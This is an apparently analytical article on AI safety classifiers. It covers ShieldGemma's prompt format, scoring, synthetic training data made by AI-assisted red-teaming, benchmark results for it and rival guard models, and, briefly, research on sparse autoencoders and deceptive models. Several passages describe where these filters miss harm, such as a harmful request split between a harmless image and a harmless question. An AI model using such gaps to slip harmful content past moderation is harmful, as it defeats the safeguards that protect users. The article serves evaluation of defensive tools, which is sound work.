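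Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who also replied to the post, thinks much of the value of sparse autoencoders lies between discovery and control. Sometimes people know which concept is causing trouble but can't collect data that isolates it. In his example, a classifier has learned to rely on gender when classifying biographies, and no labelled data separates gender from what the classifier should be using. Researchers can still inspect the latents the classifier depends on and switch off those that seem to be about gender, whereas a linear probe for gender would need the missing labels.

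A simple method that deletes tokens from the biographies also worked well, so the example was easier than Marks had expected. He says this makes him less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder cases, but he stands by the general argument. Deleting words wouldn't help with something like deception, which has no characteristic words to delete, but nobody in these studies has shown that SAEs solve such a case either.

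### Why Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2

In the March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues announced that the team would give basic SAE research lower priority. They wrote that the harmful-intent results alone would not have been enough for this decision. Negative results on other probes, steering and unlearning also influenced them, as did the difficulty of finding convincing cases where SAEs beat good alternatives. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs but didn't call them useless. The team planned to study other questions, such as how fine-tuning changes a model, how models trained to deceive work, and how reasoning models think.

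Nine months later, the same team released Gemma Scope 2. In its technical paper, Google DeepMind presents the release as a response to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study how models work and trace circuits. Outside research using the first Gemma Scope also encouraged the team. The team remains interested in large-scale circuit analysis and debugging strange behaviour, but is "less excited" about inventing new SAE designs.

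This is consistent with the change of priority, since a team can stop trying to improve a tool and still supply it to its users. The new release also drew on lessons from the March post, which had recommended fine-tuning base SAEs on chat data, tested a penalty on latents that are active too often, and named Matryoshka SAEs as a promising development.

The scale of the release is harder to reconcile with the post. Smith and colleagues had suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with far fewer resources, but the new release took far more data and computing power than the old one. The technical paper notes that full sets of SAEs take more resources than probes and steering vectors, but it does not test the new SAEs against either. It lists as open problems how SAEs compare with simple baselines on practical tasks and with steering vectors for controlling a model's behaviour.

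## How ShieldGemma classifies text and how its training data was made

ShieldGemma reads only text, unlike the linear probes in the previous section, which read activations. Google made it by fine-tuning Gemma 2 to judge whether a given text breaks a given policy.

### The prompt

Google's 2024 paper on ShieldGemma describes an input with four parts:

1. An instruction to act as a policy expert and check a text against the safety policies.
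2. The text to judge.
3. One written policy, such as "No Harassment", with a sentence or two on what it forbids.
4. The question whether the text violates the policy, with the instruction to start the answer with "Yes" or "No".

The last part also includes an instruction to explain the answer step by step. The explanation can't affect the result, because the application reads only the model's scores for the first word of the answer. Google advises developers not to let the model write beyond that word. The model hasn't had the extra safety training that a chatbot needs, so its explanations could contain unsafe text.

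Google says the format matters for performance, but its documents give different orders for the parts when there is a chatbot response to judge. The paper puts the policy between the user's question and the response, while a Google tutorial, *Evaluating content safety with ShieldGemma and Hugging Face Transformers*, puts it after both. Neither reports how much the order changes the results.

### From two scores to a probability

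Before a language model writes a word, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. ShieldGemma uses only the scores for "Yes" and "No". The sample code in Google's *shieldgemma-2b* model card turns them into a probability:

P(violation) = e^Yes ÷ (e^Yes + e^No)

If "Yes" scores 2.0 and "No" scores 0.5, this gives 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result. The developer then chooses a threshold:

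| "Yes" score | "No" score | Probability | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.38 | Allow | Allow |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | Block | Allow |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.92 | Block | Block |

At a threshold of 0.5, the application blocks a text whenever "Yes" has the higher score. At 0.9, it blocks the text only if "Yes" leads by at least 2.2. In the model card's example, the request "Create 20 paraphrases of I hate you" gets 0.73 under the harassment policy, a lead of 1, so the application would block it at 0.5 but not at 0.9.

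A probability of 0.82 means that 82% of such texts break the policy only if the scores are well calibrated. A later section covers calibration.

The formula in the paper has two extra settings, T and α:

P(violation) = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) ÷ (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a token. Google used T = 1 and α = 0 in its tests, and with these values the formula gives the same result as the simpler one.

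Raising T makes the scores less extreme. A T of 2 halves the lead of "Yes" over "No", which lowers a score of 0.82 to 0.68. When α is zero, T doesn't change the ranking of texts, so it has no effect on AU-PRC or on F1 at the best threshold.

Raising α pulls the result towards 0.5, especially when neither answer is likely. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.134. Setting α to 0.1 lowers the result from 0.82 to 0.75. If both probabilities were 100 times smaller, the model would almost certainly start its answer with some other word, and the same α would lower the result from 0.82 to 0.51. A result near 0.5 is more appropriate there because such small probabilities provide little evidence for either answer.

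### The harm types, and prompts versus responses

ShieldGemma targets four types of harm:

| Harm type | What the policy forbids | Stated exception |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | Sexual acts and other lewd content | Medical terms and sex education |
| Hate speech | Slurs, dehumanising language, and calls for discrimination or violence against protected groups | Positive references to a group |
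| Dangerous content | Content that helps people harm themselves or others, such as instructions for explosives | None |
| Harassment | Threats, bullying or abuse aimed at another person | None |

Google also trained the models on violence and on obscenity, but it doesn't report results for these two.

Each run checks one policy, so checking all four harms takes four runs per text, or eight to cover both the user's question and the chatbot's answer. In its tests, Google used the highest probability across the policies as the overall score. This catches more violations but also produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 2% of harmless messages and no two checks flagged the same one, the four together would flag 8%.

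The policies have different wording for prompts and responses. A prompt breaks a policy if it contains harmful content or tries to get the chatbot to produce some. A response breaks the policy only if it contains harmful content. When judging a response, the classifier uses the user's question as context. This matters most for short answers, because "Yes, that would work" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

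The tutorial's example for screening responses has a chatbot write an email that recommends a drug dealer. But Google's code selects the template for prompts, which has no place for a response, so ShieldGemma would judge only the user's request. Developers who copied the example would wrongly believe they were screening their chatbot's answers.

### Following a policy it was not trained on

The policy is part of the input, so a developer could in principle change it without retraining the model. A bank could forbid investment tips, and a medical service could add exceptions for questions about overdoses. A guard model with categories fixed in training would need new training data for either change.

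This may not work, because the model was trained on only six policies. It may have learned to recognise "hate speech" from the policy's title and mostly ignore the details. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists ShieldGemma among the guard models with a fixed set of categories, though the paper promotes a more flexible rival.

Google's safety toolkit page claims only that ShieldGemma "may be generalizable to other harms" and tells developers to test it regularly. The tutorial recommends writing a new policy into the prompt only with the 9B and 27B models, and fine-tuning the 2B model instead. The model card warns that ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to how a policy is worded.

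Google's best evidence comes from the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, which has 1,680 texts in eight categories. Google replaced its own policies with OpenAI's definitions, and the 9B model reached an AU-PRC of 0.907. So the model can handle unfamiliar wording. But the categories include sexual content, hate, harassment and self-harm, which overlap with harms it was trained to detect. Google also combined the eight results into a single verdict and didn't report a score for the same benchmark with ShieldGemma's own policies, so the model might have done equally well without relying closely on OpenAI's definitions.

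Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested more directly whether the 9B model responds to a change in its policy. They used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. The slur was an insult in some posts and reclaimed in others, meaning that members of the targeted group used it with pride or affection. They then added a statement to the hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation.

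The average violation probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang conclude that the model flagged less overall without getting better at distinguishing the two uses.

The larger drop for reclaimed uses is weak evidence that the classifier understood the new rule, because derogatory posts started closer to 1, where the same reduction in the lead of "Yes" changes the probability less. If the added sentence reduced that lead by 0.6 on every post, a probability of 0.50 would fall by 0.15 and one of 0.95 by only 0.04. The rise in F1 is also weak evidence, because about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a classifier that called every post reclaimed would score 0.74.

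Two other tests used policies much further from ShieldGemma's training. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, wrote 543 test conversations with business rules such as not giving discounts. These are the F1 scores out of 100:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B, the researchers' own model | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 38.2 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 |

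ShieldGemma did better than two of its best-known rivals but much worse than a general-purpose chatbot. Its lead over those rivals fits the idea that training with a written policy helps a little. The test suited ShieldGemma poorly because the test policies had a median of ten rules, and ShieldGemma is meant to check one policy at a time.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on rules from specialised fields. On finance, ShieldGemma 2B had an F1 of 0 out of 100 and the 9B model 1.9, while the best model reached 90.4. On cybersecurity, the two ShieldGemma models scored 26.8 and 51.3. The low scores are evidence that ShieldGemma follows policies poorly only if its prompt included the relevant rules. If the prompt contained its standard policies instead, the scores would show only that its four harms don't include offences such as insider trading.

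There is little evidence that ShieldGemma can follow a policy that differs much from those it was trained on. A developer who writes a new policy should test ShieldGemma with it on labelled examples before relying on the results.

### How Google made the training data

Real conversations with chatbots contain few violations and raise privacy problems, so Google had language models write most of the data. These are the quantities at each stage:

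| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Generated user prompts | 50,000 |
| Generated pairs of prompt and response | 50,000 |
| Variations for more diversity and difficulty | 20,000 |
| Conversations from a public Anthropic dataset | 14,000 |
| Total before selection | 134,000 |
| Selected for human labelling | 15,000 |
| Used for training | 10,500 |
| Kept for testing | 4,500 |

The first stage uses AART (AI-assisted red-teaming). A language model, by default Gemini, lists topics and subtopics that could lead to harmful content and explains why each could be harmful. It also lists uses for a chatbot, such as writing an email, a tweet or an FAQ. Google limited this stage to English and to the four target harms.

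The model then writes a prompt for each combination of topic, use, harm type and region. For example, the combination of hate speech, the topic "chef", the subtopic "stereotype", the use "report" and the region UK produced a restaurant worker's request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. For the second set of 50,000, another model also writes a response, which it is told to make either harmful or harmless.

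Human raters decide the labels later, because the models don't always follow these instructions. The chef example may well be harmless under the hate speech policy, which doesn't list occupations among its protected attributes.

To expand the data, one language model reads a batch of examples and suggests how to make them more varied in meaning and sentence structure. Another then writes a new example that follows the suggestion. Google generated 5,000 examples this way and another 5,000 meant to be harder to classify, and did this for both prompts and responses.

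Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset added 14,000 conversations from outside Google's pipeline. Google used only the first message from half of them, and the first message with its reply from the rest.

### Choosing what people should label

Paying people to label all 134,000 examples would have been slow, and many would have taught the model little. Google used an algorithm called Cluster-Margin to pick examples that are both uncertain and different from each other:

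1. Convert each text into a vector with BERT, an older language model, and group similar texts into clusters.
2. Have the first-generation Gemma estimate the probability p that each text breaks any policy.
3. Calculate the margin |p − 0.5| and keep the texts with the smallest margins. A text with p = 0.52 has a margin of 0.02, while one with p = 0.97 has a margin of 0.47.
4. Take texts from each cluster in turn until the batch is full.

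The last step prevents one common topic from filling the batch. If 900 uncertain texts are about weapons and 50 about religious insults, alternating between the two clusters selects equally from both until the smaller one runs out. Google also kept 10% of the texts with high margins, because Gemma can be wrong even when it is confident.

Three raters labelled each selected example, and the majority decided. For responses, they also saw the user's prompt. The test set ended up with 2,671 harmless examples and these numbers of violations:

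| Harm type | Test examples |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 895 |
| Dangerous content | 383 |
| Sexually explicit | 360 |
| Harassment | 239 |
| Violence | 70 |
| Obscenity | 40 |

The numbers add up to more than 4,500 because 141 examples broke several policies. Google had spread the generated prompts evenly across the four target harms, yet the raters found nearly four times as much hate speech as harassment. The small numbers for violence and obscenity help explain why Google doesn't report results for them.

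### Expansion for fairness

A classifier can learn to treat any mention of a group as a sign of hate speech. To counter this, Google added copies of training examples with the identity group changed. A language model looks for terms related to gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation or religion. If it finds one, such as "Japanese", a program picks another term from the same category and a language model rewrites the text to fit the new term. People then remove bad rewrites. The new example keeps the original label, so the classifier learns that changing the group shouldn't change the classification.

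Keeping the label works for a sentence such as "Japanese people should not be allowed to vote", which would be hateful about any nationality. It works less well for stereotypes that exist for only one group, since the rewritten sentence may be odd rather than hateful. Google doesn't report how many examples this step added or how much it reduced bias. It acknowledges that verdicts may still change when a different group is named, because of biases from Gemma's original training. The model card says only that the models met Google's internal guidelines on fairness.

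### Fine-tuning

Google fine-tuned the chat versions of Gemma 2, in all three sizes, to produce "Yes" or "No" after the prompt. Training ran for 4,000 steps with 16 examples per step, a learning rate of 0.000001 and inputs of up to about 8,000 tokens. Google kept the version that did best on validation data.

The models therefore processed 64,000 examples. Ignoring the fairness copies, that is about six passes through the 10,500 training texts, or about one pass if each text appeared once with each of the six policies. This is a small amount of training, so most of ShieldGemma's ability to interpret language and recognize harm must come from Gemma 2.

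### Google's results

Google tested the models on its own 4,500 examples and on two public benchmarks. OpenAI Moderation contains web text, which Google treated as chatbot responses to an empty prompt. ToxicChat has about 10,000 examples labelled as toxic or not. The rivals include Llama Guard from Meta and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. Each cell gives F1 first and then AU-PRC:

| Model | Google's prompts | Google's responses | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
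|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.825 / 0.887 | 0.743 / 0.802 | 0.812 / 0.887 | 0.704 / 0.778 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.828 / 0.894 | 0.753 / 0.817 | 0.821 / 0.907 | 0.694 / 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.830 / 0.883 | 0.758 / 0.806 | 0.805 / 0.886 | 0.729 / 0.811 |
| Llama Guard 1 (7B) | – | – | 0.758 / 0.847 | 0.616 / 0.626 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.779 / – | 0.656 / – | 0.721 / – | 0.708 / – |
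| GPT-4 | 0.810 / 0.847 | 0.713 / 0.749 | 0.705 / – | 0.683 / – |

The paper's abstract claims a gain of 10.8% in AU-PRC over Llama Guard and of 4.3% over "WildCard", a misprint for WildGuard. Both figures are differences in percentage points between the 9B ShieldGemma model's average on the two public benchmarks and the other model's. The first figure matches the average AU-PRC scores, which are 0.845 for ShieldGemma and 0.737 for Llama Guard 1.

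The second figure is a gain in F1, although the abstract reads as if it were also AU-PRC. WildGuard returns only a label, so it has no AU-PRC. The average F1 is 0.758 for ShieldGemma and 0.715 for WildGuard, and the whole advantage comes from the OpenAI Moderation benchmark. On ToxicChat, WildGuard beats both the 2B and 9B models, which contradicts Google's statement that every size outperforms every rival.

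The F1 comparison also favours ShieldGemma because Google used the best threshold for each test set, while WildGuard has no threshold to adjust. Google took the rivals' scores on the public benchmarks from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap.

Model size made little difference. Google reports that average AU-PRC on the public benchmarks was 1.2 points higher for the 9B model than for the 2B model, and 1.7 points higher for the 27B model. The 27B model's lead came from ToxicChat, and it did slightly worse than the 2B model on OpenAI Moderation. It also had the lowest AU-PRC of the three on Google's own prompts. An outside comparison, *PAM* (2025), found an average F1 of 0.67 for the 2B model and 0.66 for the 9B model across seven benchmarks. The 2B model is therefore the sensible first choice for the four standard harms, since it takes much less compute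 to run. A larger model is worth considering mainly for custom policies.

### What synthetic data and an in-house test can bias

Google drew its test examples from the same pool as the training examples and used the same process to label both. ShieldGemma could therefore learn how Gemini phrases harmful requests and how the raters decide borderline cases, while WildGuard and GPT-4 could not. Google concedes this advantage for the comparison of individual harm types, where GPT-4 did much worse than ShieldGemma. For example, GPT-4 labelled 76% of the hate speech as harassment. Many of these labels would be defensible outside this test, since a hateful message can also be abusive towards a person.

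The paper also doesn't describe any step to keep related examples together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If a harder variation of a training prompt ended up in the test set, the model would have been trained on a similar prompt.

Scores on the public benchmarks are less susceptible to this problem. The 9B model's AU-PRC was 0.894 on Google's prompts and 0.782 on ToxicChat. Some of this drop may come from the artificial style of the training data, but ToxicChat also differs in its definition of harm and its share of harmful examples, so we can't tell how much.

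Google's test set makes it hard to predict how ShieldGemma will perform in practice, because about 41% of the examples break a policy, far more than most services would see. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages. On Google's test set, 85% of the messages it flags would be real violations (its precision), and its F1 would be 0.82, close to ShieldGemma's result on prompts. On a service where 1% of messages break a policy, the same classifier's precision would be only 7%.

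The way Google selected test examples has the opposite effect. It chose most of them because the first Gemma was unsure about them, and ordinary messages are probably easier to judge. ShieldGemma might therefore flag fewer than 10% of the harmless messages on a real service. Google's figures are not enough to measure either effect, and Google warns in the model card that the training and test data might not represent real use.

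Google also warns that the models may miss harm that is implicit in a culture, a particular concern with prompts that a language model wrote in English. The models may also be too strict and block useful answers, and Google recommends that developers adjust the threshold for their own application. To do this well, developers need labelled examples from their own users, the kind of data Google designed its pipeline to avoid collecting.

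## ShieldGemma 2 and other open models that screen images

ShieldGemma 2 scores "Yes" and "No" the same way as the text version, but judges images rather than text. According to the text of Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card*, Google fine-tuned it from the 4B chat model of Gemma 3, which can read images. The card's metadata names the base model instead.

The standard set-up checks each image against three policies and returns a probability for each policy. The prompt has no place for a caption, a user's question or a chatbot's answer, so the model assesses only the image.

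### The policies and two borderline photographs

The policies forbid the following:

- **Sexually explicit content:** graphic sexual acts, including pornography and erotic nudity.
- **Dangerous content:** anything that facilitates or encourages real-world harm, such as building firearms or promoting terrorism.
- **Violence and gore:** "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous violence", for example excessive blood, extreme injury or the moment of death.

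Unlike the text version, ShieldGemma 2 has no policy against hate speech or harassment. A racist caricature with no blood or nudity would probably not violate any of its three policies.

Suppose a news photograph shows a man at the moment he is shot. The violence policy lists the moment of death as an example of gratuitous violence, so the answer is "Yes" on a literal reading. But a newspaper may have a good reason to print the picture, in which case the violence may not be gratuitous. The prompt favours the literal reading, because in it the model is told to follow the policy's exact language and add no interpretation.

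A photograph of open-heart surgery shows nobody committing violence, but it does show a lot of blood, and the policy has no exception for medicine. The model would give the photograph the same score on a medical site as on a site that collects gore for entertainment, because it evaluates only the image.

A medical publisher could raise the threshold for this policy, but that would also let through more real gore. Writing an exception for surgery into the policy would be closer to what the publisher wants, but Google warns that ShieldGemma 2, like the text version, is sensitive to wording. Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) say they did not fine-tune the model for any policies beyond the three. The publisher would need to test either change on its own labelled photographs.

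### How Google made the training images

Google took natural images from WebLI, a dataset of images and text from the web, and selected those relevant to the three harms. It generated the synthetic images itself. The model card lists the main steps of its pipeline:

1. Define the problem.
2. Build a taxonomy of topics and subtopics for each policy, with a range of demographics, contexts and regions.
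3. Write image queries, which are prompts for an image generator.
4. Generate the images.
5. Analyse the attributes of the images.
6. Check the quality of the labels.

The taxonomy lets Google control how varied and how severe the images are. As an invented example, 20 subtopics of dangerous content, 5 settings, 6 regions and 3 levels of severity would give 1,800 queries. A mild one might ask for fireworks on a kitchen table, and a severe one for a half-built bomb on the same table. Training on both would help the model learn to judge the image by the bomb rather than the kitchen.

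Google calls the pipeline adversarial, meaning it is designed to produce images that are hard to classify. The adversarial data gave a small but useful gain. Leaving it out lowered performance on dangerous content by 2.4 points, according to a table in Zeng and colleagues' paper.

The model needs training on both photographs and synthetic images because it screens users' uploads, which are mostly photographs, as well as the output of image generators. Synthetic images also help when photographs of a harm are rare or hard to collect, since a generator can produce as many variations as needed. But if most of the harmful examples are synthetic and most of the harmless ones are photographs, the model could learn to detect generated images instead of harm.

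### Google's results

Google tested the model on about 500 images per policy. These are the F1 scores out of 100, each at the best threshold. The last row is calculated from the share of violating images in each set (39%, 67% and 32%).

| Model | Sexually explicit | Dangerous | Violence and gore |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 88.6 | 93.7 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B without fine-tuning | 82.5 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
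| GPT-4o mini | 80.3 | 91.0 | 57.3 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 63.0 | 55.7 | 53.8 |
| Flagging every image | 56 | 80 | 48 |

ShieldGemma 2 averages 89.1, compared with 82.3 for the untuned Gemma 3. Zeng and colleagues describe the 89.1 as an area under the precision-recall curve, but it matches the average F1.

Fine-tuning helped most by reducing false alarms on dangerous content. With 500 images, the published precision and recall imply that Gemma 3 wrongly flagged about 100 of the 165 harmless ones, compared with about 14 for ShieldGemma 2. However, ShieldGemma 2 missed more dangerous images, about 27 compared with about 18 for Gemma 3.

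The comparison with LlavaGuard, an open image guard from 2024, is less informative because Google judged every model on Google's own policies. LlavaGuard's categories include weapons, substance abuse and disasters, so it may flag a picture of a rifle that Google's policy allows. Its precision on dangerous content was 68%, about what random flagging would achieve, since 67% of the images in the set broke the policy. This suggests that the two policies define dangerous content differently, and it is weak evidence of how well LlavaGuard applies its own policy.

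Google also generated these test images with its own pipeline, which gives ShieldGemma 2 the same kind of advantage the text version had. Because the images are synthetic, the scores don't measure how well the model classifies real photographs.

### Other open models

Google's *ShieldGemma 2* page listed no successor in July 2026, but other developers have released many newer image guards. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which introduces another one, compares guards from Meta, Nvidia and several research groups. These are some of the main options:

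| Model | Size | What it reads | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4B | One image | Three written policies |
| LlavaGuard 1.2 | 7B | One image | Nine categories, which developers can adjust or switch off |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 11B | Text with an image | Fixed list of hazards |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | Text with one or more images | Fixed list of hazards |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 3B, 7B | Text, images or both | Fixed |
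| SafeGuard-VL | 7B | One image | Any written policy |
| SingGuard | 2B, 4B, 8B | Text, images or both, and chatbot responses | Any written rules |

Llama Guard 4 replaces two earlier Meta models, one for text and one for images (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026). Its hazard list follows the one from MLCommons, an industry group, according to *Protect* (2025). Some developers build the guard into the chatbot. For example, SafeLLaVA 13B, from the South Korean institute ETRI, answers questions about an image and sorts it into 20 safety categories at the same time.

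The guards also differ in whether they explain their verdicts. LlavaGuard gives a rating, a category and a reason, and GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Explanations help people who review the decisions, but they take time to generate. *SafeVision* (2025) offers a mode that explains and a faster one that only classifies. SingGuard can stop after a confident first verdict and reason only about the harder cases.

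These models have different licences. Anyone who downloads ShieldGemma 2 has to accept Google's Gemma licence and its list of prohibited uses. Meta releases the Llama Guard models under its own Llama licences. Developers should check the terms of each smaller project, because a public download doesn't guarantee the right to use a model commercially.

### Conflicting results on sexual images

Several groups have tested ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench, a public set of about 10,000 real and generated images in 11 categories. For sexual images, it scored 72.9 out of 100 in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026). *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 76.7 from its own test and gives Google's figure as 64.2.

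Different labels may explain some of the gap. Zeng and colleagues relabelled benchmark images according to Google's policies, and their paper shows several that were labelled sexual in the original dataset but that Google does not consider sexually explicit. When fewer images count as violations, the same classifier usually gets a lower F1.

ShieldGemma 2's F1 of 76.7 is lower than the 78.6 it would have scored by flagging every image, since 683 of the 1,054 images in that test were unsafe. It caught 94% of the unsafe images, but its precision implies that it flagged about 93% of the safe ones too. LlavaGuard scored 84.6 with far fewer false alarms, but took 4.1 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 for ShieldGemma 2.

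Panchal and colleagues work for the company that sells KidsNanny, which came first in their test. One of their figures for ShieldGemma 2 must be wrong. They report that it caught only 40% of the 155 unsafe images that contained text, and so missed 93. But its recall on the full set, which includes those images, implies only 44 misses.

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, reports very different results. People in Ghana, Nigeria and India prompted image generators and submitted about 26,000 images that they considered harmful. ShieldGemma 2 rated 55.5% of them safe, meaning that all three probabilities were below 0.5. Among images submitted as sexually explicit, it rated 85% safe.

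ShieldGemma 2 flagged nearly everything in one test of sexual images and very little in another. The participants' standards probably explain much of the difference. Some objected to the "sexual intimacy" of a generated picture of two people sharing an umbrella, which Google's policy would presumably allow. Others objected to a cat's eye because of its association with witchcraft, or to a Sikh man smoking. A classifier with three general policies could not reliably catch such images at any threshold.

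The study also shows that ShieldGemma 2 can flag an image without correctly identifying the harm. It flagged half of the images that people had submitted because of stereotypes or bias, although none of its policies covers these. Rastogi and colleagues found little agreement between the harm people saw and the category the model assigned. The set contains no images that participants considered harmless, so it can't be used to measure how often the model raises false alarms.

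### Tests with other harms and policies

Piao and colleagues gave ShieldGemma 2 an overall score of 47.3 across nine UnsafeBench categories. It scored much higher on sexual images than on hate (24.1) or self-harm (15.0). Developers who need to screen for hate or self-harm can't expect the model's three standard policies to cover them.

To test whether guards follow a changed policy, the same researchers used 62 pairs of nearly identical images. They had edited the harmful detail out of one image in each pair, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. They labelled the images under five policies, from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss. ShieldGemma 2 scored 27.5 overall and LlavaGuard 44.2. Some of these policies are deliberately strange, so ShieldGemma 2 might still be able to follow a modest exception for surgery, but the result gives a publisher little reason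 to assume that it can.

Changing rules remain difficult even for newer models trained on them. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, reports 74% accuracy for its own model when rules changed, compared with 65% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL 8B.

### Harm that arises from image and text together

A user might upload a photograph of a locked bicycle and ask, "What's the quickest way to open this?" Neither the photograph nor the question is harmful alone, but together they may be a request for help with theft. Running both ShieldGemma 2 and the text version of ShieldGemma would not help, because the first classifies only the photograph and the second only the question.

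ShieldGemma 2 processes the words on a meme, but Zeng and colleagues say that harm arising from the combination of words and picture is beyond its scope. Panchal and colleagues tested the model on 44 images in which any harm lay mainly in the words. It flagged 21 of the 25 unsafe images, but also 14 of the 19 safe ones. Its F1 score was 70, again slightly below the score of about 72 for flagging every image.

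*SingGuard* has the broadest comparison of guards on images with text. These are average F1 scores across eight datasets of images with text and six of images alone, plus two of the individual datasets with text:

| Model | Images with text | VLSBench | MM-SafetyBench | Images alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard 8B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| LLaVAShield | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
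| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Google designed ShieldGemma 2 to judge images alone, but it did surprisingly well on images with text. It beat both Llama Guard models, which can read the text and image together, so accepting both inputs does not guarantee better performance.

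This may not reflect skill, though, because F1 is easy to score highly on when most examples are harmful. If 95% of a dataset is harmful, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.97, and *SingGuard* doesn't report false alarms for these datasets. The test also used a common interface that expected every model to answer "safe" or "unsafe", while Google trained ShieldGemma 2 to answer "Yes" or "No" about one policy. The model's best score on images alone was 0.82 for hateful memes, although it has no policy on hate. These mismatches make it doubtful that the test measured the classifier as Google intended people to use it.

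The two leading models have advantages, because Ant Group built SingGuard and LLaVAShield's developers created two of the eight datasets with text. Most of these datasets also contain few or no cases like the bicycle, where the image and the text are each harmless alone. Ant Group's new benchmark includes such cases by splitting a harmful request between an image and a text.

Developers who use ShieldGemma 2 can partly compensate by also checking the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot explains how to cut through a bicycle lock, the harm is in the text, and a text guard with a suitable policy may catch it. This doesn't work for memes that users post directly, since there is no answer to check.

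## Independent comparisons of ShieldGemma with other guard models

The text version of ShieldGemma will probably perform worse at checking a chatbot's answers than Google reported. In outside tests it usually scores below both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and the gap tends to be wider for chatbot responses than for user prompts. But developers of rival models ran most of these tests, often on datasets that include harms ShieldGemma's policies don't cover.

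### Scores on public datasets

The main exception is GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets that IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* calls the first independent benchmark for testing AI safety. IBM's own Granite Guardian models took the top places. Of the 15 guard models ranked, ShieldGemma 2B came 13th and ShieldGemma 9B came 14th.

Two other comparisons come from papers that introduce competing guard models. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents Alibaba's guard models. All scores in the table are F1 out of 100.

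| Test | Promotes a rival? | ShieldGemma 2B | ShieldGemma 9B | ShieldGemma 27B | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench, English prompts | No | 77.2 | 77.4 | – | 82.5 | – |
| GuardBench, English responses | No | 64.9 | 61.3 | – | 77.4 | – |
| Liu, Gao and colleagues, prompts (6 datasets) | Yes | 9.4 | 68.8 | – | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| Liu, Gao and colleagues, responses (5 datasets) | Yes | 27.2 | 55.7 | – | 65.0 | 78.0 |
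| Qwen Team, prompts (7 datasets) | Yes | – | 70.4 | 70.0 | 79.4 | 85.8 |
| Qwen Team, responses (7 datasets) | Yes | – | 62.2 | 65.9 | 70.7 | 79.9 |

ShieldGemma 9B ties with Llama Guard 3 on prompts in Liu, Gao and colleagues' paper and trails it by nine points in the Qwen Team's, largely because the papers calculate averages differently. Liu, Gao and colleagues weight each dataset by its size, so ToxicChat makes up 41% of their average for prompts, compared with one seventh of the Qwen Team's. Llama Guard 3 scores only about 53 on ToxicChat, so it does much better in the Qwen Team's average.

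The two papers also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. They report identical WildGuard scores on every dataset they share, and two of those scores match the figures in Google's paper, so they probably all come from the same original run. The Qwen Team's ShieldGemma figures on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation also match Google's, so they use the best threshold for each dataset.

Both papers give their own models an advantage. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and a tester can count "controversial" as safe or unsafe. The Qwen Team uses whichever choice scores higher on each dataset, and its 8B model averages 90.0 on prompts. With the same choice on every dataset, the average is about 86, barely above WildGuard's 85.8. Liu, Gao and colleagues trained GuardReasoner partly on the training portions of four datasets that they also used for testing.

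ShieldGemma's best result was on OpenAI Moderation, whose categories are close to ShieldGemma's own policies. Liu, Gao and colleagues measured an F1 of 78.6 for the 9B model on this benchmark, just below Llama Guard 3 (79.7) but well above WildGuard (72.1) and their own 8B model (72.0).

### Why outside scores fall below Google's

Two of the datasets, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful prompts. A guard can't raise a false alarm on them, so its recall follows directly from its F1:

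recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

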